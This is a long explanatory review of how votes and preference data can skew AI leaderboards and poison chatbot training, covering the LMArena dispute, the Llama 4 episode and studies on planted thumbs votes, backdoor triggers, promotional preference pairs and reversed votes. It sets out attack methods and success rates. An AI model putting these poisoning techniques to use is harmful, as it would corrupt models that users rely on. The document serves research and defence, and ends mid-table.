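In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena disputes its critics' claim that private testing can add 100 points or more. It says that this figure came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread of scores, and that the true advantage is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes and disappears as new votes come in.

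A rough calculation supports the smaller figure. After 3,000 votes against evenly matched opponents, a score has a standard error of about 6 Arena points. The highest score among 50 equally good versions will on average be about 2.2 standard errors, or 14 points, too high. A gain of 100 points from only ten versions would require their scores to have a standard deviation of about 65 points, far more than chance would produce after that many votes.

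The second way is to use real differences between the versions. Voters may really like some versions more than others, and the company can keep the most popular one. Unlike an advantage from luck, this one does not disappear with new votes. LMArena sees it as a benefit, because the site "helps providers identify their best models". That is true if the voters' favourite is also the most useful model, but a version can also win because voters like its style.

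### Who gets the votes

Singh and colleagues also objected to how the site distributed its data. A developer gets more questions and votes to learn from when its models appear more often. They estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 models with downloadable parameters had received a combined 29.7%. On some days, the site selected models from OpenAI or Google up to ten times as often as those from smaller developers such as the Allen Institute for AI.

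LMArena replied that open models' share was 40.9%, not the 8.8% it attributed to the paper. The figures differ mostly because Singh and colleagues' 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. Including models that can be downloaded but aren't fully open source brings their total to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure. LMArena also said that it showed the best models more often, whoever made them, because visitors preferred using them.

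Singh and colleagues trained models on different amounts of Chatbot Arena data to test its value. As they raised its share of the training data from zero to 70%, a model's win rate on a test called ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the experiment did not measure how the site's voters would rate the models. The objection is fair, although Singh and colleagues describe ArenaHard as drawn from the same kind of questions. Knowing what visitors tend to ask may help a developer even without the votes.

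LMSYS had publicly described private testing since March 2024, so their paper is only partly right that the site had an "unstated policy" of letting selected companies test many versions. But LMArena promised in its reply that a future policy would "explicitly state" that companies could test several versions at once, which suggests that the earlier policy had left this unclear.

Both sides had interests in the dispute. Several of the paper's authors worked for Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena, and they disclosed this. LMArena's customers include companies whose models it ranks.

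### Llama 4 and the taste for style

In April 2025, a version of Meta's Llama 4 tuned for voters, called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, reached second place on Chatbot Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Many people assumed it was the model Meta had released to the public. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that users soon noticed the public version lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the one on the site.

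LMArena published more than 2,000 of the votes, along with the conversations' results, so that people could examine them. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, it said Meta had customised the model "to optimize for human preference" and should have made this clearer. Meta had labelled this version experimental. The Decoder reported that the unmodified version did much worse when it entered the ranking.

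Visitors honestly preferred the experimental version's answers, and there is no suggestion that Meta planted votes. Hidden names and a test for unusual voters would therefore not have made a difference. The flattering ChatGPT update that OpenAI released later the same month had also done well with honest voters.

In Surge AI's example of the style that won, the model was asked what time it was and responded with bullet points, bold text and emojis but no simple answer. The company examined 500 votes from the site and disagreed with 52% of them. It thinks visitors often choose an answer that looks impressive over one that is correct. Surge AI sells evaluations by paid raters, so it benefits when people distrust free votes. Votes cast at random would disagree with its judgments about half the time, so the 52% figure would be damning if it applied to all the votes. The disagreement may partly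 reflect how hard it is to choose between two good answers.

The site tries to correct for style. It can add a term for length or formatting to the Bradley-Terry formula, so that part of a victory counts towards the style and only the rest towards the model. For length, using the scores from the first section, the formula becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\big(s_A - s_B + \gamma\,(\ell_A - \ell_B)\big)$$

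where $\ell$ is the length of an answer and $\gamma$ is the voters' general preference for longer ones. The calculation estimates $\gamma$ together with the scores. If the longer of two otherwise equal answers usually wins, $\gamma$ accounts for this and the models' scores stay equal.

A longer answer is sometimes better because it explains more, and the correction may then take away credit that the model deserved. It also can't correct for features that nobody has measured, such as a cheerful tone. It doesn't protect against planted votes either. When Min and colleagues repeated their 25-model test on a ranking corrected for length, the promoted models still rose by about four places on average.

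In 2026, the site added a separate measure of factual accuracy to its text and search rankings, according to Mehr News. It extracts claims from the answers and checks whether they are true. This should help readers notice a model that is popular but unreliable.

### The rules in late 2026

Singh and colleagues asked for five changes, including a limit of about three private versions per company at a time and the publication of every score. Arena has adopted neither of these. Under the rules of April 30, 2026, companies may test as many versions as the site has room for, and they receive the results privately. An unreleased model may take part in up to 80% of the votes.

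Other rules have become stricter. If a company tested a model privately before release, the site marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. In its reply to the paper, LMArena had planned to do this only for companies that tested more than ten versions at once. The site also keeps a public list of retired models. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of the 243 models they studied had been removed without an announcement, while the site listed only 47 as retired.

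The Llama 4 case also led to a rule for companies that want a score for a model shortly before releasing it. They must confirm in writing that the public will get the same model, and Arena removes the model from the ranking if the two differ. This prevents a company from winning votes with one model and releasing another, but a company can still tune a model for voters and release it, so that everyone who uses the model gets the style that won the votes.

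The stakes have also grown. In January 2026, LMArena reported more than five million monthly users and a valuation of $1.7 billion. It sells evaluations to AI companies and said these sales were running at more than $30 million a year.

The operators said in January 2025 that they knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking. Both attack studies used simulations, not the live site. No known public account describes a real vote-planting campaign since then, but this is weak evidence that none has happened. A careful campaign would look like ordinary voting, and a company that sells evaluations has little reason to publicize a successful attack. Arena invites visitors in its FAQ to submit as many votes as they like.

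A campaign for a product would be even harder to find. As on compar:IA, hiding the models' names would not stop it. Its voters might favour different models at different times, depending on which answer mentioned the product. The test for unusual voters is based on preferences between models, so their choices could appear normal. Their votes might hardly affect the ranking, but developers would still receive them in the data.

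## The MIT experiment: changing a model through one user's thumbs votes

The Chatbot Arena studies measured how planted votes move a ranking, but they didn't train a model on the votes. Hilel, Bhagwat and colleagues, who work mainly at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), did train one in *LLM Hypnosis* (2025, revised 2026). They wanted to test whether one ordinary user could teach a chatbot something false just by writing prompts and pressing the thumbs buttons.

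After training that included planted votes, a small model often picked a false statement in a multiple-choice test. It rarely repeated such statements in its own words, but it did adopt an insecure way of writing code.

### What the attacker controls

A thumbs vote produces a training example made up of a prompt, an answer and a rating. The attacker supplies the prompt and the rating, and the model writes the answer. The attacker can't see or edit the training data, and can't know whether the company will train on the votes.

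This looks like a severe restriction, because a user can't give a thumbs-up to a claim that the model never makes. The user can tell the model to make the claim, but then the vote seems to reward following the instruction, and there is no obvious reason for the model to repeat the claim to someone who didn't give that instruction.

Hilel and colleagues found a way around both problems. Their prompt contains a wanted and an unwanted answer and leads the model to give one of them more or less at random. The attacker then upvotes the wanted answer or downvotes the unwanted one. Because the prompt supplies the wording, the attacker has more control over the answer than voting alone would allow. The attacker also wastes hardly any requests, because either answer allows a useful vote.

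Attackers can do damage with prompts even if they can't vote. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Human Feedback*, attacked a training process in which a reward model rated the answers. They looked for prompts that drew toxic answers the reward model still scored highly, and also tried adding text to prompts to steer the answers. When such prompts made up 1% of the data, the trained model's answers were up to twice as toxic whenever a chosen keyword appeared. That attack depends on mistakes in the reward model, which an attacker who can also vote doesn't need.

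### Why the model has to be undecided

The method works best if the model gives the two answers about equally often. A simplified calculation shows why. Let $p$ be the chance that the model gives the wanted answer to the attacker's prompt, and suppose there are only two possible answers. Training changes the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. An up vote on the wanted answer pushes the log-odds up in proportion to $1-p$, and a down vote on the unwanted answer in proportion to $p$. The attacker gets to cast the first kind of vote in a share $p$ of attempts and the second kind in the remaining $1-p$. The average push per vote is therefore

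$$p\,(1-p) + (1-p)\,p = 2p(1-p)$$

This is largest at $p = 50\%$ and falls to 4% of its maximum at 1% or 99%. If the prompt ordered the model to give the answer the attacker wanted, the attacker could vote it up every time, but training could hardly make an almost certain answer more likely. If the model almost always refused, a single up vote would have a large effect, but the attacker would rarely get to cast one. The formula ignores KTO's own weighting of examples, which is the same for every answer at the start of training if the developer weights up and down votes equally.

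In the researchers' workshop poster, OpenAI's GPT-5 gave the wanted answer to such a prompt 43% of the time, Qwen 2.5 47% and Zephyr-7B 68%. By the formula, even a 68% rate leaves 87% of the maximum push. The GPT-5 figure suggests that a large commercial model can be made to answer at random in the same way. Hilel and colleagues could not train GPT-5 on the votes, so they could not test whether the votes would change it.

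### Why the votes affect other prompts

A vote on this artificial prompt helps the attacker only if it also changes the model's answers to ordinary questions. It can, because the same parameters produce both. Training makes the wanted answer more likely after the attacker's prompt, and several different changes to the parameters could have that effect. The model could learn a narrow habit, such as preferring the first of two options when asked to choose at random. It could also learn that the statement is a good answer to questions on that subject, which would affect its answers to other users.

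To encourage the second lesson, the researchers made the attacker's prompt resemble the question whose answer they wanted to influence. In one version they put that question in the prompt itself. This raised the success rate, but the attack also worked without it.

### The multiple-choice results

Hilel and colleagues used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with seven billion parameters. In the basic experiment, they trained it on 2,000 examples using KTO, the method for single answers marked good or bad. Planted votes made up 200 of the examples (10%), and the other 1,800 came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of rated answers. A run took less than an hour on one high-end graphics processor.

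The researchers had a language model write false statements in advance, combined them with prompts and assigned the ratings by program, so no real users took part. The false statements included descriptions of an invented animal and made-up financial news, such as a 9% fall in the S&P 500 share index in one day. The researchers then offered the trained model a false statement and an ordinary one and measured how often it preferred the false one. The last column, calculated from their figures, gives the change on the Bradley-Terry scale described in the first section.

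| False content | Before training | After training | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animal | 5% | 51% | +3.0 |
| Invented animal, with the ordinary question in the attacker's prompt | 5% | 65% | +3.6 |
| Financial news | 34% | 80.7% | +2.1 |

These are large changes for 200 votes, but they are easy to overstate because random guessing between two options scores 50%. At 51%, the model had stopped rejecting the invented animal but did not favour it. The 65% score indicates a preference, though a moderate one. The false news ended higher mainly because the model already rated it fairly plausible before training. The poster gives 86.7% for the news instead of 80.7%, with no explanation for the difference.

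The test statements also came from the same pool as the training examples. A model may therefore prefer a statement because it resembles text it was rewarded for, without having learned the claim as fact.

After the training, the model scored almost the same on a short test of general knowledge, so a company that checked only its usual benchmarks would probably not have noticed that the votes had changed the model.

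### What the model wrote in its own words

The attack was much weaker on open questions, which are what chatbot users mostly ask. When the researchers asked about the invented animal without offering any options, the false claims did not appear in the model's answers after training on up to 5,000 examples. With 10,000 examples, half of them planted, the success rate reached only 16%. The rates given on the poster are 11% for the animal and 8% for the false news "at large training data volume".

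OpenAI's GPT-4o gave each of these answers one score for repeating the planted claim and another for subtler influence, such as an unexplained negative tone. The first score counted for 70% of the total. An answer could not count as a success on tone alone, so the low rates include only answers that repeated at least part of the claim. This seems a fair test of whether the model had learned it.

The model was also trained differently for the two tests. For the open questions, the researchers lowered the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, to a fifth of its earlier value and went through the data three times instead of once. They did this partly to keep the model from collapsing, or losing its ability to write normally. The settings used for the multiple-choice test may therefore have been too aggressive to produce a usable chatbot, and no company would knowingly release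 a collapsed model.

*LLM Hypnosis* claims in its abstract that preference tuning can perform "durable knowledge-level updates". This is too strong for the invented facts, because the researchers did not test whether the effect survives further training, and there was little effect in free conversation.

In the insecure-code test, the planted votes favoured code that connects to a website without checking that the site is genuine. Such code appeared in 60% of the trained model's open-ended answers. A program can detect the missing check, so this result doesn't depend on an AI judge's opinion. In the paper's first version, the trained model scored 53% on a test of insecure choices, compared with 0% to 3% before training. Hilel and colleagues conclude there that "a few hundred" planted votes are enough to change a model's behaviour, but that run used 2,000 planted votes, or 40% of its 5,000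 examples.

A likely reason for the gap between code and facts is that training multiplies the odds of an answer, so its effect depends on how likely the answer already was. A change of 3.0 in the log-odds multiplies the odds by about 20. In a choice between two statements, that takes the invented animal from 5% to 51%. In free text, a particular false claim about an unknown word might have had a chance of one in 100,000, and 20 times that is only one in 5,000. Code without the security check is common enough in training data that the model could already write it before anyone voted. The odds in this example are invented, but the pattern agrees with the results.

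### The doubtful evidence on DPO

Hilel and colleagues repeated the basic experiment with DPO, which uses pairs of answers, instead of KTO, and kept the model, the data and the poisoning ratios the same. They call the result "comparable" and say in the abstract that the vulnerability is not specific to one method. The success rates they report for this comparison, 11% and 5%, are too low to support that claim strongly.

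An attacker might also find it harder to supply the data, because thumbs votes don't come in pairs. On a product that shows two responses side by side, a prompt that gets each of two answers half the time would produce both in half of all attempts and the same answer twice in the rest.

Other experiments suggest that DPO is sometimes a poor way to poison a model, even for attackers who write the answers themselves. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes a test in which 10% of the pairs favoured negative remarks about AI whenever a certain topic came up. The attack succeeded 30% of the time on a Pythia model and 7% on a Qwen model. The paper suggests this is because DPO trains the model to rank the planted answer above the other one, which doesn't necessarily make the planted answer likely. As the first section explained, the DPO loss can fall while both answers become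 less likely, so a model can prefer the planted answer to the other one and still write something else. The same reasoning may explain why a model does better at choosing a false statement than at producing one.

But DPO does not reliably protect against poisoning. In *DPOison-VL* (2026), an attack on a model that answers questions about images remained effective through five rounds of DPO training with 8% of the data poisoned. On two of the three tasks, it was already strong after the second round. The conditions under which DPO resists poisoning are not yet clear.

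### Number or share

An attacker who needed 10% of the votes would have little hope against a popular product. If a company trained on a million votes, the attacker would have to plant 100,000 of them. A single user is a threat only if a fixed number of votes is enough, however many honest votes the company collects.

Hilel and colleagues say the attack's success depends on the number of planted votes, not their proportion. With 10,000 clean examples for every 100 planted ones, a poisoning ratio of about 1%, the attack still succeeded 73% of the time in multiple choice. They also say that ordinary feedback helps the planted behaviour generalise. But this evidence comes from one small model, and the open-ended results don't show whether the number or the ratio matters, because the run that reached 16% had both the most planted votes and a ratio of 50%.

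The best evidence on this question comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They studied backdoors, behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase. They trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving larger models proportionally more text. In that text they hid documents that taught the models to write gibberish after the trigger.

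The attack failed with 100 such documents but succeeded with 250 at every model size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 poisoned documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and only 0.00016% of the largest's. If success depended mainly on that share, the attack should have weakened steadily as the models grew.

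Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, which is closer to training on votes. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests, but included poisoned examples in which it complied after a trigger. Raising the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had almost no effect on the attack's success. A similar experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, gave the same result.

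Some of this may come from how models train. They learn in batches, adjusting their parameters after each one. Souly and colleagues suspect that an attack needs a certain number of adjustments that include poisoned data, and their attack was less efficient when they packed many poisoned examples into each batch. The MIT experiment used batches of 33 examples. At that size, 200 planted votes mixed at random with 1,800 clean examples appear in about 59 batches, while 100 planted votes among 10,000 clean examples appear in about 86. Diluting the votes can therefore increase the number of adjustments they affect, which would help to explain the 73%.

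The finding may not apply directly to votes. The attackers in the Souly experiments wrote the whole text of every poisoned example, which a voter cannot do. They also needed the behaviour to appear only after a trigger, whereas a seller wants ordinary questions to produce a recommendation. Anthropic, which took part in the study, limits the finding to "simple backdoors designed to trigger low-stakes behaviors". Further clean training after the attack slowly weakened the backdoor, so a company that retrains on fresh votes every few weeks might gradually remove a planted preference unless the attacker kept voting.

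The most important difference is in the clean data. In the fine-tuning experiment, Souly and colleagues included one harmful request without the trigger for every poisoned one, so poisoned examples always made up half of the harmful requests. They increased only the harmless examples a hundredfold, and these were unrelated to the behaviour under attack. No clean example showed the model refusing a request that contained the trigger. Similarly, a public dataset was unlikely to contradict claims about the invented animal, because nobody uses its name.

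Both studies therefore support the claim that unrelated data offers little protection against planted examples, however much of it there is. They don't show that the share of planted examples never matters, because neither measured what happens when honest examples contradict the planted ones on the same question. In that case the share probably still matters, as in the first section's product example, where the number of planted votes needed grew with the number of honest votes on that question.

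### Filters and the companies' response

Hilel and colleagues did not test any of the filters a company might apply before training, and they acknowledge that providers may already block such attacks. Their experiment fed the votes directly into preference tuning, whereas OpenAI and Meta combined users' votes with other reward signals, which may weaken an attack on the votes alone. Neither company has described training a chatbot with KTO on raw user votes.

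The planted votes that the researchers tested would be fairly easy to spot, because they come from one user, share a recognisable kind of prompt and concentrate on one subject. The duplicate and template checks described in the section on BlenderBot 3 would have a good chance of catching them, and a trusted rater who read the conversation would see that the user had supplied the answer. A company could also exclude votes on conversations in which the answer merely copies the prompt. It would lose some honest votes, because people who ask for proofreading or a quotation from a document get answers that repeat much of what they sent.

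The attack is more convincing as a warning about feedback policies. Under the terms described in the first section, a vote can bring the whole conversation into OpenAI's or Anthropic's training data. A filter can then inspect the prompt, but the prompt also becomes part of the training example, which the attack relies on.

The researchers say that they contacted major providers. No provider is known to have replied publicly, confirmed that the attack works on its system or described a defence against it. Nobody is known to have independently replicated the experiment with KTO. The DPO tests above are not replications, because they used different attackers and behaviours. For now, the claim that a single user can change a chatbot is based on one group's simulations with small models.

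### Would it work for a brand?

Hilel and colleagues did not try to promote a product, so whether votes could do this can only be inferred from their other experiments. Favouring a well-known brand seems closer to the code experiment than to the invented animal. A model asked to recommend a vacuum cleaner already names several established brands, some more often than others. The planted votes would only have to make one of these answers more common, and the model would not need to learn anything new.

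Suppose a model recommends a certain brand first in 10% of its answers, and planted votes raise the log-odds by 3.0, as in the invented-animal test. By the earlier calculation, the brand would then come first in 69% of answers. The same change would have no visible effect for a new brand that the model would otherwise name once in 100,000 answers. On this reasoning, planted votes would help an established company more than an unknown one, although the unknown company has more reason to try.

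The false news concerned real institutions that the model already had plenty of information about, such as the US Federal Reserve, yet it appeared in at most 8% of open-ended answers, according to the poster. A familiar name is not enough when the model doesn't already contain the claim. A campaign to get a known vacuum cleaner recommended more often would therefore have better prospects than one to make the model say that the vacuum cleaner won a test that never took place.

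Planted votes would probably work less well for promoting a brand than for insecure code, for two reasons. First, the insecure code always contained the same small change, whatever the programmer had asked for, while a product recommendation has to fit the buyer's budget, home and needs. The model might therefore learn to recommend the brand only when a question closely resembles those the attacker used. Second, few honest users vote on whether a program checks a website's identity, but some buyers will vote against a poor recommendation, at least on popular product questions.

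## Experiments that make a model promote a brand

The MIT experiment did not settle whether votes could make a chatbot recommend a product. Other researchers have come closer to testing this by training models on comparisons in which the winning answer mentions a chosen company. After a few thousand such comparisons, some models named Coca-Cola or Starbucks in almost every answer, although the Starbucks result needed a special phrase in the prompt. In most of these experiments, the attacker could write the winning answers, which a user with only a vote button cannot do.

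### Adding promotional answers to the data

*Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who slips extra comparisons into a public dataset used to train chatbots, to make the model mention a certain name favourably or unfavourably. The researchers tested six names, including Coca-Cola, the drug company Pfizer and the oil company Shell, with two sentiments and two datasets, for a total of 24 attacks.

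Google's PaLM 2 model wrote the promotional answers by rewriting good existing answers to mention the name. In at least half of the added pairs, a promotional answer beat an answer that had lost in the original data. In the rest, the losing answer expressed the wrong sentiment about the name. The researchers assigned the winners themselves instead of collecting votes.

The researchers added 2,000 pairs (4.6%) to one dataset, which contained 44,000 of Anthropic's comparisons, and 3,500 pairs (1%) to the other, which contained 349,000 comparisons derived from votes on the discussion site Reddit. They also put promotional answers among the examples for supervised fine-tuning. The table shows how often the reward model then scored a promotional answer above the answer people had originally preferred.

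| Dataset | Sentiment | Trained on clean data | Trained with the added pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Favourable | 31% | 95% |
| Anthropic | Unfavourable | 14% | 80% |
| Reddit | Favourable | 62% | 91% |
| Reddit | Unfavourable | 67% | 89% |

None of the added pairs compared a promotional answer with an original winner. The preference probably spread to such comparisons because answers that mentioned the name with the right sentiment won every added pair they appeared in, and no sign of quality predicts the winner so consistently. The reward model's accuracy on ordinary comparisons stayed at about 72%, so a developer who checked only that figure would have missed the manipulation.

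### How repeated selection multiplies mentions

Baumgärtner and colleagues then trained a chatbot with best-of-N selection. The chatbot generated 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and the researchers trained the chatbot on the highest-scoring answer to each. They did this three times.

Selection can make a rare mention common. Suppose a share $p$ of the answers mentions the name, and the reward model always scores such answers highest. The chance that the best of $N$ answers contains the name is then

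$$1 - (1-p)^N$$

If a reward model always chose an answer containing the name when one was available among 32, a name that appears in 1% of the model's answers would be in the winning answer 28% of the time. If the retrained model then used the name in 28% of its answers, the name would be in the winning answer almost every time in the next round. Real reward models are less consistent, and in most of the experiments one round could roughly double the share of answers that mention the name.

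The researchers counted an attack as successful if mentions with the intended sentiment kept rising and reached at least 10% after three rounds. By this standard, 18 of the 24 attacks succeeded. In ten of the twelve favourable attacks, the top-scoring answer praised the name on at least 95% of test prompts. The name would probably appear less often in a product that shows users an answer without selecting it by score. Unfavourable mentions were harder to produce, and in five attacks they stayed at 3% or below.

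A reward model trained on clean data offered some protection. When the researchers used one to choose among the poisoned chatbot's answers, it seldom picked an answer that mentioned the brand until most of them did. They therefore recommend getting the reward model's data from a trusted source, or at least from a different source than the fine-tuning examples. They did not retrain the chatbot on the clean reward model's choices, which would have been a stronger test.

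### Promotion on cue in 22 models

In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested many more models. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini add a mention of Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration to some of the preferred answers in Anthropic's comparisons. For example, when a user asked how long it takes to get from New York to California, the altered answer asked whether they would be driving a Tesla. The rejected answers stayed the same. The altered pairs made up 3% of the data (about 4,800 of 160,800), and the researchers trained 22 open models on the mixture with DPO.

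They also ended every altered prompt with the same short, everyday question, which served as a trigger like those in the backdoor experiments of the previous section. With the trigger in the prompt, mentions of the four names rose by an average of 0.7 percentage points in the most resistant model, Yi-1.5-9B, and 82 points in the most vulnerable, Qwen1.5-14B. Starbucks was easier to promote than Tesla. Its mentions rose by 18 points in the median model, while Tesla's rose by four.

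The untampered models mentioned Tesla slightly more often than Starbucks, so these results don't support the previous section's suggestion that a brand is easier to promote if the model already names it often. But both names were very rare, and coffee may fit into more conversations than electric cars do.

Without the trigger, mentions usually stayed within two points of their normal level. This makes the attack much less useful to a seller, because customers have no reason to type the trigger. The attacks in *Best-of-Venom* needed no trigger, but the chatbot sometimes mentioned the name in almost every answer, even when it was irrelevant to the question, and users would soon notice that.

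The choice of trigger mattered too. In Llama 3 8B, mentions of Tesla rose by 97 points when the trigger was an out-of-place technical word, but by only seven when it was "please", possibly because many unaltered prompts also contain "please" and are followed by answers that don't mention Tesla. If so, honest examples do protect a model when they directly contradict the planted ones.

### Larger models are not reliably safer

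Many model families come in several sizes, so Fu and colleagues could compare small and large models with similar training. The table shows the average rise in mentions, in percentage points, when the prompt contains the trigger. Sizes are in billions of parameters.

| Family | Rise in mentions, by size |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 8 (0.5), 29 (1.5), 16 (3), 31 (7), 78 (14), 54 (32) |
| Qwen1.5 | 37 (4), 82 (14) |
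| OLMo | 10 (1), 15 (7) |
| Gemma 2 | 11 (2), 9 (9) |
| Yi-1.5 | 2 (6), 0.7 (9) |
| Llama 2 | 67 (7), 12 (13) |

The larger Qwen models were mostly more vulnerable than the smaller ones, while the larger Llama 2 model was much less vulnerable than its smaller version. Other differences between models matter at least as much as size. Llama 3 8B averaged 43 points, while its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, averaged 18 despite being the same size. With so much variation, two sizes per family can't establish a trend, but the results contradict the idea that a larger model is automatically safer. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to today's leading commercial models.

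The training step made a bigger difference. The average rise for Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, was 86 points when the researchers used the altered answers in supervised fine-tuning, compared with 4 points when they used DPO. Fine-tuning trains a model to write the altered answer, which DPO doesn't necessarily do. A company that fine-tunes on answers with a thumbs-up may therefore be more exposed to manipulation than one that uses the same votes to build preference pairs.

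### What a small share of altered pairs can do

Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoning ratio from 0.01% to 5%. They found that the logarithm of a name's frequency rose roughly in a straight line with the ratio $r$. For Tesla in Qwen1.5-14B, the line was

$$\ln f = 154\,r - 7.36$$

where $f$ is the share of answers that mention Tesla. Each additional percentage point of altered data therefore multiplies the mentions by about 4.7. The next table gives the share of answers that the fitted lines predict for three models, and the rise that the researchers measured at 3% in their main test.

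| Model | Predicted at 0% | At 0.1% | At 1% | At 3% | Measured rise at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 0.07% | 0.08% | 0.19% | 1.2% | 1.3 points |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.06% | 0.07% | 0.25% | 4.5% | 5.6 points |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 0.06% | 0.07% | 0.30% | 6.5% | 64.8 points |

At a poisoning ratio of 0.1%, or about 160 altered pairs, the researchers' formula predicts hardly any increase in mentions of Tesla. This seems to contradict their conclusion that even a minimal amount of poisoned data can substantially change a model. The formula also fits the most vulnerable model poorly. It predicts only a tenth of the measured effect at 3%, and at 5% it predicts that an impossible 140% of answers will mention Tesla.

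Fu and colleagues kept the size of the dataset fixed, so the number of altered pairs rose together with their share. Their experiment can't show which of the two mattered, so the apparent dependence on share doesn't necessarily contradict the finding by Souly and colleagues that a nearly constant number of poisoned examples is enough.

### Reversing votes without changing the answers

*Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studies a weaker attacker, who cannot edit the options people compare and can only reverse some of the votes. The attacker could do this through fake accounts, malware on voters' devices or bribed raters, and aims to promote a target or demote a rival.

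The attack works because a reward model gives similar scores to similar options. If options that resemble the target start winning, the target's score rises, even if nobody has voted on it. One method that Wu and colleagues tested reverses the votes in which the losing option was most like the target. This simple method often did as well as one that needs much more computation.

The researchers tested their attacks on simulated robots and video games, on ratings of home and kitchen products from Amazon, and on a language model's safety data. They usually judged success by whether the reward model scored the target above other options, which doesn't show that a chatbot would recommend it. In many tests, reversing 1% to 10% of the votes achieved nearly complete success. On the safety data, reversing 0.3% was enough, or roughly 90 of 30,000 labels. That figure comes from a single run and concerns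 harmful answers, so it can't be used to estimate how many votes a company would need to promote a product.

The mathematics of a reversed vote is simple. Let $d$ be answer A's lead over answer B in a Bradley-Terry model. During training, a vote for A pushes $d$ up with strength $1-\sigma(d)$, and a vote for B pushes it down with strength $\sigma(d)$. Changing a vote from A to B removes the upward push and adds the downward one, so the total change is

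$$\big(1-\sigma(d)\big) + \sigma(d) = 1$$

whatever the model currently predicts. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, use the same property in a simplified version of DPO. Because each reversal has a fixed effect, they can treat the attack as a search for the smallest set of votes whose effects add up to the desired change.

Ordinary users can only add their own votes, not reverse other people's, so they need about twice as many to have the same effect. If A leads B by 60 votes to 40, reversing ten of A's votes produces a tie, while doing so by adding votes for B takes 20.

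Attackers can also choose votes that are hard to dispute. *RLHFPoison* (2023) describes an attack that makes a reward model favour longer answers. The attack reverses the preference only in pairs of answers that an untampered reward model had scored almost equally, where either choice would look reasonable.

Wu and colleagues tested several leading defences designed for other kinds of poisoning, and none worked consistently. On the safety data, the attack still succeeded almost completely after they applied the defences to the votes. Most work on reversed labels concerns classification, where a label can be plainly wrong, such as "dog" on a picture of a cat. Nobody can prove that a preference for one vacuum cleaner over another is wrong, even if it is unusual.

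### When honest votes favour the brand

A brand can also gain when every vote is honest. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) studied a model whose answers are better when they promote a brand. Voters choose these answers for their quality, but the vote doesn't record the reason, so training rewards the promotion too.

To create such a model, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to give two kinds of answer about equally often when a prompt contained a certain common phrase. One kind was accurate, safe and full of the chosen content, such as praise for Nike. The other left out that content and was unhelpful or dangerous. The model then wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 ranked the answers by quality, and the researchers paired the best with the worst.

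The researchers ran their most detailed tests with the word "AI" as the chosen content. For these tests, they also recruited 20 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and each person picked the best and worst of four answers to each of 50 prompts. The researchers repeated the ranking by GPT-4.1 with three brands, but did not repeat the human survey.

| Chosen content | Judge | Only the best answer contained it | Only the worst answer contained it |
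|---|---|---|---|
| The word "AI" | People | 36% | 1.3% |
| The word "AI" | GPT-4.1 | 41% | 0.12% |
| Tesla | GPT-4.1 | 37% | 0.02% |
| Nike | GPT-4.1 | 39% | 0.16% |
| Coca-Cola | GPT-4.1 | 39% | 0.06% |

In most of the remaining pairs, neither answer contained it. GPT-4.1 did not favor the word "AI" itself. When it compared two versions of an answer that differed mainly in that word, it chose the one without the word 79% of the time.

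Training on these pairs raised the share of answers with the word from 19% to nearly 100%, with both DPO and reinforcement learning. Choosing the best of 16 answers raised the share from 20% to 60%. Hahm and colleagues tested only this kind of selection for the brands, and mentions of all three rose.

The reward model had learned to score answers higher for the word "AI" itself. Between two nearly identical answers, it scored the one with "AI" higher 77% of the time, and by 0.61 points on average. By the formula in the section on GPT-4o, a lead of that size would raise a 19% share to 45% with $\beta$ at 0.5, and to 99% with $\beta$ at 0.1. The experiment used a $\beta$ of 0.001, which hardly restrains the model, so the rise to 100% is less surprising than it sounds.

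Selecting answers with a reward model that wasn't biased toward the word still raised the word's share. The researchers tried four reward models that preferred answers without the word when all else was equal, but the share rose because the better answers contained it. The share stopped rising when the researchers removed the difference in quality. With only a slight difference, choosing the best of 16 answers raised it from 11% to 33%.

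These results depend on an artificial model. Its answers without the promotion were deliberately bad, while a good commercial chatbot can recommend several brands equally well. The researchers also used a reward model based on the same votes to train two models that had no link between quality and the word. The word's share rose only from 10% to 21% in one and from 11% to 15% in the other. Hahm and colleagues leave open whether the problem occurs in normal training. A weaker link might arise by accident, for example if the best-written reviews in a model's training text favoured one brand.

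The researchers also tried to repair the training. Two of three reward models designed to ignore irrelevant features slowed the spread of the word, but the answers then improved less. Collecting new votes and retraining for several rounds had the same drawback. The researchers also proposed a test that flags prompts whose answers fall into two distinct groups with different scores, but more than half of the flagged prompts were false alarms.

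### What a group of ordinary users could match

The experiments differ most in what they allow the attacker to control. The table includes the MIT experiment for comparison.

| Experiment | Who writes the answers | Who picks the winners | What the model did |
|---|---|---|---|
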